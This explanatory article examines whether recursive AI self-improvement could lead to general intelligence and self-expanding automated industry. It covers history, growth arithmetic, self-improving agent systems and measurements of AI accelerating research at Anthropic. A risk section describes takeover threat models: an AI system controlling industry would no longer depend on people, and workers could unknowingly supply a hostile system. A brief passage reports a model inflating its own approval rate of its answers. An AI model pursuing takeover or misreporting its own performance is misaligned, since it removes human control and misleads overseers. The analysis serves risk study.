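# Whether a self-improving AI system could reach general intelligence and then automate the production of physical goods and infrastructure

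## The claim, its steps and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve later AI systems, including their ability to improve AI. Some researchers expect it to cause an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in what AI can do, and to result in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do, across fields, at a competitive cost. On this view, AGI could then operate machines and run industry, building more mines, power stations, chip plants and robots without human labour. "The singularity" is an older and looser term for a supposed point after which machine-driven technological change is too fast or too strange for people to predict.

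The idea goes back to the 1950s, but researchers have only recently had measurements to test it against. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point to signs over the past year that AI systems are speeding up AI research. Faster AI research is still far from factories that build factories, and evidence for one step between them is often poor evidence for the next.

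### The five premises

Written out, the claim has five parts:

1. AI can do the research that improves AI.
2. The resulting loop keeps accelerating.
3. The loop produces general ability, and not only skill at narrow tasks such as optimising code.
4. General ability extends to controlling machines and running production.
5. Automated production can expand itself, with machines making more machines.

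Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming all the earlier ones are true, should give about a one in three chance that they are all true. But the premises depend on one another less strictly than the numbering suggests, and the effect of a false premise on the argument depends on which premise it is.

Premise 2 depends on premise 1, since without AI doing research there is no loop to accelerate. Premise 3 depends on the loop but not on its acceleration. A loop that advanced AI research for a few years and then faded might still produce general AI, if general ability was close enough. People could also get there without the loop, through more chips, more data and more human research. Premise 4 requires a general AI, however it came about. Premise 5 does not strictly depend on premise 4, because in principle many specialised control systems might run a self-expanding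 industry without general intelligence. But nobody runs an economy that way, so in practice the case for premise 5 rests on premise 4.

The loop in premise 2 may also depend on the later step of automating industry. It may stall because chips or electricity run short, and automated industry would supply more of both. Cunningham and colleagues model a version of this in which better AI raises economic output, which pays for more computing, which improves AI again. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on robot factories that build more robot factories, includes the same feedback on a larger scale. A loop that stalled for lack of hardware could therefore restart later, but only as fast as construction allowed.

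People who argue about the claim often conflate three questions: whether a step is possible, whether it follows from the step before, and how fast it would happen. We can know that a step is possible and still know little about how fast it would happen. Bacteria show that physical systems can copy themselves, but not how fast factories could do so. A factory complex that took forty years to build its successor would satisfy premise 5 but change very little.

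### From von Neumann to seed AI

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply it to history. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and colleague Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam reported the conversation in only that one sentence, which does not mention machine intelligence. Vinge (1993) noted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress.

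Von Neumann began separate work on machines that build machines in the late 1940s. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his conclusion that complexity has a "critical size". Machines below it can make only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make more complex ones, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". This is a precursor of premise 5, but von Neumann pictured his machines picking ready-made parts from a practically unlimited supply, whereas an industrial economy has to make the parts.

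The statistician I. J. Good applied the idea of an explosion to intelligence at least three times in six years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an explosion would "clearly" occur. The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided (in the text as Vinge reprints it) that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

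Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his argument has a gap. If each machine can design a better one, the machines will keep improving, but it doesn't follow that the improvements will be large. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 50 percent better and the next 25 percent, with the gain halving every time. Every machine still designs a better one, but ability levels off at about 2.4 times the starting point. If every redesign gave 50 percent, ten of them would multiply ability by about 58. Good's passage gives no reason to expect constant gains rather than halving ones, so it goes from premise 1 to the explosion and skips premise 2. Cunningham and colleagues make the point in economists' terms, saying that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs into a bottleneck.

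Good had been more careful three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There, builders start with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they reach the level of a human baby, and for a little more, that of the baby Newton. They then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good uses "unquestionably" here too, but he explains in an endnote that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever happened before in any science. A single large burst that later died away would fit that definition. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. He guessed the date would be 1978.

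Good wrote very little about the industrial half of the claim. According to its abstract, the 1965 paper tries to make the brain less mysterious with a theory of how groups of neurons combine, because he thought an ultraintelligent machine would need vast artificial neural circuitry. In the 1962 essay, he briefly mentions "low-grade robots", which the main machines would design and whose brains would sit inside those machines. He mentions them to explain why there would be unemployment, and does not discuss who would build them or from what materials.

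Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run "what if" trials in their heads. Minds that ran such trials much faster would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals, and they would create even more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". This argument supports premise 2 only by analogy, and it doesn't address the halving series above. Vinge was clearer than Good about how the process might fail. Hardware progress could level off because people proved unable to automate the design work behind it, in which case premise 1 would be false. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that ends four years from now.

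Good's loop could begin only once a machine surpassed every human designer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that it could begin earlier. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) used the term "seed AI" for an AI that improves itself to the level where "it can decide what to do next". In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that such an AI could start with little intelligence, because any degree of intelligence, no matter how primitive, becomes a tool for building more. Yudkowsky's version fits present conditions better than Good's, because AI systems that cannot replace a human researcher can still take over part of the research.

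It also makes premise 2 harder to take for granted, since a weak tool may add only a little. Yudkowsky later called the matter an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he started again from Good's paragraph and recast it as a question about growth rates when a mind reinvests its abilities in itself. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him in 2008, objected on historical grounds. In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson imagined a company that plans to invent tools that help its own staff invent better tools. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in all of human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

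Three cases is a low count, though not zero, and the tools themselves did not do the inventing in any of them, so the precedents may be a poor guide in either direction. Still, today's small self-improvement loops look the way Hanson would expect. Zhang and colleagues report that when language models criticise and revise their own answers, the gains flatten out within a few rounds, and the revised answers are often worse without outside feedback.

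### How a language model gets better

The current debate centres on language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first phase of training, a program feeds the network an enormous quantity of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the program adjusts the weights to make the correct one slightly more probable. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any text and has learned a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning in the process.

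Post-training makes the model useful. Engineers train it further on examples of good answers, and on problems with answers that a computer can check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explains that the model attempts a problem, an automatic test marks the answer right or wrong, and the next stage of training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. Salvaggio is sceptical about self-improvement but credits this method with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics. He questions whether progress on tasks with checkable answers brings progress on the other skills needed to improve an AI, such as noticing that a line of research has failed. That doubt is relevant to premise 1 as well as premise 3.

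A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so it does not improve from day to day as people use it. Improvement comes when its developer trains a successor or changes the software around it. The "self" in "self-improvement" is therefore usually a family of models and the company that makes them.

A successor can be better because of more compute, better data or better methods. Compute is processing power, which developers use to train models, to run them (inference) and to test research ideas in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Developers can also do more with the same compute. By one measure in the same paper, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019,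 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

AI can write the code, suggest the method, launch the test and read the results, but a given test takes the same amount of chip time whoever thought of it. Working out how much this matters requires two calculations.

### Elasticities and the bottleneck rule

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1 percent more compute gets a laboratory 0.5 percent more research, the elasticity of research with respect to compute is 0.5. For larger changes, a constant elasticity acts as an exponent, so doubling the compute multiplies research by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The laboratory needs four times the compute to double its research.

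Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1 percent better AI yields 0.6 percent more research, and 1 percent more research yields 0.5 percent better methods, then 1 percent better AI yields 0.3 percent better methods. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop as the product of the elasticities around it, and whether AI progress would keep accelerating by itself depends on the total strength of the loops.

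The bottleneck rule is simpler. If nobody can speed up one part in *n* of a job, the whole job speeds up at most *n*-fold, however fast the rest becomes. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law. In symbols, if everything else goes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)/*s*),

which approaches *n* as *s* grows. If half the work resists, the limit is 2x. If one task in 20 resists, it is 20x. The approach to the limit can be slow. Take a research project of 20 weeks, one of which is an experiment that nobody can shorten. Make the other 19 weeks of work ten times faster and the project takes 2.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 7. Make them a hundred times faster and the speed-up is still only about 17.

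Elasticities also fall as a bottleneck begins to bind. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI system whose training needs two processes, where AI helps to improve only one of them and their computing costs add together. If the costs start out equal, a 1 percent gain in the improving process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. Once that process is nine times as efficient as the other, the same gain raises overall efficiency by only 0.1 percent. Growth therefore speeds up and then stalls, unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Growth also stalls when a component is already near its natural limit. For example, code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

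Sceptics can easily overuse the rule. It assumes that the slow part is necessary and that its size stays fixed, but people under pressure find ways round slow parts, such as replacing an experiment with a simulation or choosing experiments better and running fewer. The cap is also sometimes very high. At 20x, a field makes twenty years of progress in one. It is true that there will always be a bottleneck, but we learn almost nothing from that without an estimate of *n*. Enthusiasts often quote *s*, the speed-up on the tasks where AI helps most, as if it were the speed-up of the whole.

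### Why the physical steps matter for risk

Risk analysts have a reason to care about premises 4 and 5 that has little to do with economic growth. An AI system runs on chips in data centres, and people make the chips, keep the power on and replace the parts that fail. While people do this work, an AI system that killed or disabled most of humanity would soon lose its hardware, and people who saw an AI system acting against them could, in principle, withhold what it needed. An AI system that controlled automated industry would not need people for power, chips or repairs. Forethought observes that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion would, other things equal, make a takeover possible sooner.

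This protection is weaker than it sounds, because an AI system that needs people's labour does not necessarily need their agreement. Forethought expects robots to take over physical work only after a stage in which people do it under AI direction, perhaps wearing cameras and microphones so that an AI system can advise each worker in real time. These workers could keep an AI system supplied without knowing what their separate tasks contributed to. To use their leverage, they would have to notice the danger, agree about it and stop work together, quite possibly while relying on the same systems for their wages and food.

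AI could also cause serious harm well before any of this. A system that helped a small group make a pathogen or shut down a power grid would need no robots, because the group would do the physical work. Nor does dependence on people restrain a system that causes a disaster by mistake, or one whose aims do not require it to keep running afterwards. The need for human labour is an obstacle to a lasting takeover by machines that must maintain themselves, but the other disasters require neither premise 4 nor premise 5. For some of them, a narrow system that is very good at biology or at breaking into computers would be enough.

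## What counts as an AI system improving itself

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement from other learning by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A spam filter that learns from today's messages will catch more spam tomorrow, but it isn't recursively self-improving because it will go on learning in the same way.

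Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, sort the whole field by the two questions in their title. Their answers use a few terms. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor. The software around the model (its instructions, memory, tools and stopping rules) is the harness. The improver is whatever proposes changes, evaluates them and decides which to keep. One round of improvement is then

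X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k), F(k)],

where X is the thing that improves, F is the feedback, I is the improver and k counts the versions. If I stays the same in every round, the process is ordinary optimisation. It becomes recursive when X includes the improver. "Who drives it" is a question about F, which may be a person's opinion, a test result, another model's judgement or a standard that itself changes over time. The two questions are independent, since a person can drive changes to the improver, and an automatic test may change nothing beyond a single answer.

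Four different processes go by the name of self-improvement:

| Process | What changes | Who or what judges the change | Does the improver get better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program rewrites its own code | Any part of the program | In the strictest design, a mathematical proof | Yes, if the rewrite covers the part that looks for rewrites |
| An agent improves its own tools and prompts | The harness around a fixed model | Usually a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks | In part, because the model stays the same |
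| A model makes training material for its successor | The successor's weights | An answer checker or another model | Perhaps, if the successor makes better material |
| A company's AI workforce does research for the next model | Methods, data, code, chips | Experiments and human staff | Yes, if the next model is a better researcher |

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which scores future success and takes computing costs into account. It looks for a rewrite and a proof that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine runs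 the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher.

The proof has to show that waiting for a later rewrite would not be better, because the search continues if the machine leaves its code alone. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every accepted rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources, so a small improvement cannot block a larger one that the machine could have proved useful.

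In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber said that no practical implementation of the Gödel machine existed yet. People who have since built self-improving systems have dropped the requirement that a system prove a change is an improvement before making it. The difficulty is partly logical. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must skip any improvement that it cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) contains a related theorem that no program can judge every proposed improvement correctly. If a program could, a programmer could write a candidate that runs this checker on itself, then performs badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it, which would make the checker wrong either way.

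The theorem still allows a checker that never approves a bad change but misses some good ones, and a system with such a checker could keep improving for a long time.

The practical difficulty is worse, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a network with billions of weights will respond to a new tool, and the only way to find out is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. The effect depends on the model's training and on the task, even though more tools ought to help, and a testing tool that suits one setup can confuse the agent in another.

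### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and records the results. It began with one agent, made up of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and edits its own code to add it. The program then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

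After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, up from 20 percent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents came up with modest techniques, such as viewing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts and having another model choose the best. The archive mattered because scores fell at rounds 4 and 56 in the line that led to the best agent, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded the agents from those rounds.

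Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing. Its gains tapered off quickly while the full system kept improving, which is evidence that the later agents were better at modifying agents. But the language model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents never changed. The experiment also assumes that an agent that is better at fixing software is better at redesigning itself. This is reasonable because both are coding tasks, but redesign also requires some idea of what to change.

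The improvements carried over to other models. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the starting harness scored 19 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23 to 33 percent. A company that replaces its models every few months can therefore keep some of its earlier gains, though how much depends on the model.

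### Testing whether the improver got better

In 2026, researchers made more of the improving program itself modifiable. Liu and colleagues describe two systems, Hyperagents and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Hyperagents combines the agent and the program that modifies it in a single editable program. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to build new versions from by the estimated success of their descendants, because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

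A better final agent does not prove that the improver got better, since a mediocre improver that never changes will also produce a better agent if it runs for long enough. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call for a "swap test", in which researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare the resulting systems. They found that only four of 26 studies claiming a better improver made such a comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor is not a swap test, because the editor and the agent under repair change together over a full run. Among the 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving, only 22 percent evaluated two or more reruns of the whole loop, so some of the published gains may be due to luck.

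Liu and colleagues report two controlled comparisons, with different results. In the first, a system called MetaRSI-v1 gained 7.2 points in its second term of improvement with an updated improver and 4.9 without the update. Over five terms, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The updated improver's lead grew from 2.3 points in the second term to only 5.5 over all five, and the gain per term shrank with both improvers. Making the update also took extra resources, which were counted separately. The second comparison involved AIDE², a system that rewrites research agents. Its researchers compared one of the agents it had discovered with the original improver, running each three times. The two finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better.

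Other results also show early gains followed by a plateau. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can repeatedly improve agent systems, the first candidate usually produced most of the gain. Where a run had five or more candidates, record scores were less than half as frequent in the second half of the later rounds as in the first. In one long run, the only two late gains came from revising the harness and then retraining the model to suit it. This pattern looks like the stall that Cunningham and colleagues predict when AI improves only one of two processes that a system needs. If so, some of the plateaus come from holding the model fixed, and would not limit a company that can change both the model and the harness.

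The strength of the model matters too. *Dalek* (2026) describes an experiment with STOP, a program that improves other programs and then receives its own code as input. Its average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. The paper also cites a finding that, on equal budgets, automatic changes to the harness do not consistently beat using more computation on each task.

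### Models that train their successors

A harness can only use abilities the model already has. Changing the model's weights takes new training, and models now produce much of the material for it. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter selects the useful attempts, and engineers train the model on them. In Absolute Zero, the model also invents the problems, and a computer checks the answers by running code. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, mentions an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to make about a thousand training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring), far more than he could have made himself.

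The improver can get better here, because a stronger model may set more useful problems for the next one. But engineers usually still choose the training method, and the results depend on how the model's answers are judged. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and gets worse where it cannot. In one case that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, a model judging its own answers accepted more and more of them, though their accuracy stayed the same.

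Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point to another limit, model collapse. When each generation of models trains on text from earlier generations, rare and varied material gradually disappears, and using a larger model does not prevent this. The danger is mainly in training on unfiltered output. A filter that keeps only correct proofs adds information that the raw output lacked, though it can still narrow the range of what the model produces.

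### AlphaEvolve and the company-level loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, shows how an improvement can pass through a company and back to the model. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and decides what counts as better by writing a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from a database, gives it to Google's Gemini models along with other past attempts, and prompts them for an edit. It then applies the edit, scores the new program and stores it with its score for later rounds.

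One search produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. Another sped up a kernel, a small, heavily used piece of code, by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. By the bottleneck rule, the kernel therefore took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved no more than that. Ten separate savings of 1 percent would cut training time by a little under 10 percent. The saving in labour was larger, since a few days of automated experiments replaced months of engineering.

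AlphaEvolve mostly does not improve itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) does not count it as a self-evolving agent because it improves programs for particular tasks, not the agent that writes them. AlphaEvolve can, however, evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts. The more important feedback loop runs through Google as a whole. Gemini generates a faster kernel, the kernel makes Gemini cheaper to train, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with better models. This loop is weak because the saving is only 1 percent.

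Google has since used the system more widely. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, the company now regularly uses it to help design its next AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The report does not give the resulting gain in Gemini's abilities, so it does not show how much stronger the self-improvement loop has become.

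AlphaEvolve automates one kind of research task, while a company's AI workforce would do many, such as writing code, running experiments and eventually choosing which ideas to pursue. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a scale from Anthropic that starts with people writing all the code and ends with agents that design and train their own successors. They place most published work in the middle, where agents carry out or delegate tasks and people audit the results. They warn that their survey may miss the most advanced work because companies choose what to publish.

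### Three hard cases

A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run, and programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. Suppose they add a technique that makes compiled programs 10 percent faster. They use the old compiler to translate the new one, which can now speed up other programs but does not yet run faster itself. They then use the new compiler to translate its own source code, which produces a version that runs about 10 percent faster, but repeating this step gives no further speedup.

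The compiler has improved itself once, with an idea that people supplied. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It runs from self-modification, through weak recursive self-improvement within a fixed method, to strong recursive self-improvement, in which the system also gets better at improving itself. The compiler is at the weak level at most, because nothing in its loop proposes the next technique. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong level.

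Toner and colleagues report that some observers compare AI research tools to the modern programming languages that replaced machine code. The comparison is partly fair, because better languages helped people write still better ones without causing runaway improvement. But an AI system, unlike a programming language, can suggest what to build next, so the comparison gets weaker as AI contributes more of the ideas.

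AI-designed chips are harder to classify, because the thing that improves is neither the model nor its harness. They still belong to the company-level loop, and Toner and colleagues count better hardware as part of AI research and development. A better chip lets the same model run more experiments for the same money. Designing a chip often takes years, so this benefit arrives slowly, and it can be smaller than it sounds. AlphaEvolve's first contribution to a Google chip removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that design software used later in the process independently caught the same thing. The change showed that AI could take part in chip design, but it may not have improved the finished chip.

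When an engineer at an AI company asks a model for code, reads it and accepts it, the model may still be contributing to its own improvement. If the code helps to train a better model, and that model writes better code, each version helps to make the next, even though a person approves the code. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) argues that this way of working automates the typing and leaves the judgement to people, who have more and more to review. Some commentators go further and call it ordinary coding under human control, sold as self-improvement. They are right that people drive the change, but that doesn't remove the feedback between versions.

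A company could test how much the engineer contributes by accepting every change that passes its automatic checks, without human review, and seeing whether the next model is worse. If the model is no worse, the system is effectively improving itself. A worse model would mean that the engineer's judgement was responsible for part of the improvement, and as long as human review is necessary, it limits how fast the system can improve.

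### The objection about the "self"

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. A company's self-improvement loop contains a model, a harness, a training process and a set of tests, and a model that gives good feedback on one of these may give poor feedback on another. He adds that agents are mostly copies of the same trained model, so a large team of them is less varied than its size suggests. He compares such a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, amplifying the same sound with each pass until it becomes noise.

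Improvements can compound even when no single system improves itself, just as a species can change a great deal over many generations without any animal improving itself. Suppose a better model designs a better chip, the chip makes more experiments possible, and the experiments lead to a better model. The strength of that loop is the product of three elasticities, and the calculation is the same whether or not the model, the chip and the laboratory are separate things. Chen, Wang and Qu write that automated research compounds "across systems, not within one". *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) also treats the loop, rather than the model, as the unit of progress.

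The comparison with a microphone applies to a system that receives only its own output, and model collapse is roughly what we would expect from it. But many of the loops in use also take in information from outside the system. When AlphaEvolve proposed a kernel, Google timed it on real chips to see whether it ran faster. Such a measurement can correct a mistake that every copy of the model shares.

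The harder part of the objection concerns work that can't be scored this way. More than two thirds of the self-improving systems surveyed in *MetaRSI / RSI2* check their results against a target that a machine can verify, and whether a field has a loop at all depends more on having such a target than on how good models are at the work. Much research has no such target. Salvaggio describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the people who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they carried on with approaches that were plainly failing and made poor use of feedback. In a laboratory, people can step in and abandon a failing approach, but the loop then continues only as fast as they can make those decisions.

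## How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best public estimate of how much a company's AI is speeding up its own AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Other figures from Anthropic are much higher. Its engineers add eight times as much code as they did in 2024, and some of its staff think AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

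All of these numbers could be right, because they describe different steps between writing code and having a better model. An engineer who produces eight times as much code hasn't done eight times as much research, since research also involves deciding what to test and making sense of the results. Researchers who work several times faster still have to wait for experiments to run. Better methods are only part of why models improve, because developers also train them with more compute. We should expect the effect of AI to shrink at each step.

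As recently as early 2025, the effect on writing code seemed to be negative.

### The trial that found a slowdown

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the developers still felt faster with AI. The measured slowdown applies to early-2025 tools used by people on code they already knew. The developers' misjudgement remains more relevant, because most later figures on research speed-ups also depend on what people believe about their own work.

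METR started a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In results reported in February 2026, tasks now took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, and the new developers 4 percent less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9 percent.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI had dropped out of the study. More developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once and could no longer say how long a single task had taken.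 METR therefore calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. Such experiments get harder to run as AI gets more useful, and the newer evidence comes mostly from inside AI companies, without a control group.

### Eight times as much code

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

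The bottleneck rule gives a rough estimate of how much a speedup in coding overstates the overall gain. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and the other half reading, planning, talking and interpreting results. If coding becomes eight times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job goes 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time at, all, the job would go only twice as fast.

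But the eightfold figure is an amount of code, not a speed, and people can move time into or out of coding. If every piece of research needed as much code as before, code would increase only as fast as research, which can at most double under the strict rule, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Either the researchers are using code in place of other work, perhaps by building three versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to build, or much of the new code has little value.

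Take the first possibility. Economists often describe output that depends on two inputs with a formula like

research = code^0.5 × other work^0.5,

where the exponents come from the assumption that each kind of work used to take half the time. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which is a measure of how easily code can replace other work. If code comes to take half as much time to produce relative to other work, researchers use about 1.4 times as much of it relative to other work when the elasticity is 0.5, twice as much when it is 1, and four times as much when it is 2. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code would mean at each elasticity for researchers who divide a fixed working day to get the most research done.

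| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, and only a huge gain in coding speed can explain so much extra code. A smaller gain is enough if code is a good replacement, because researchers then spend most of the day on it. Anthropic could narrow down the gain in coding speed by publishing how much time its researchers now spend on code, but the estimated gain in research output would still be a little under 3x.

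The line count is a bigger worry. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and research only doubles. If nobody would have bothered to write half of the remaining code by hand, the gain drops to 1.4x. Some of the new work does look like this. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic lists this among the work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The fixes are useful, but the company would have assigned someone to them if they had been worth four years of an engineer's time.

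In one respect, the calculation underestimates the speedup, because it counts only AI's help with code. Researchers also use AI to read papers, plan experiments and analyse results.

### What the staff think

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would with no AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

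METR had already criticised an earlier survey of this kind, which was part of the risk report Anthropic published in February 2026. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the model it assessed was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

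Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that speed-ups informally reported by Anthropic's staff had reached about 12x by the autumn. The increase is believable, since the models had improved, but the figure itself is harder to trust. The developers in the 2025 trial couldn't tell a speed-up from a slowdown, and people who now hand most of their coding to agents have even less recent experience of how long coding takes without them.

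### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models improve avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on what staff believe or how many lines of code they merge. If AI is speeding up research, models should be improving faster. METR looked for this in the most thorough outside study so far, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For the eleven weeks to the end of October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

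The main measure of progress was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

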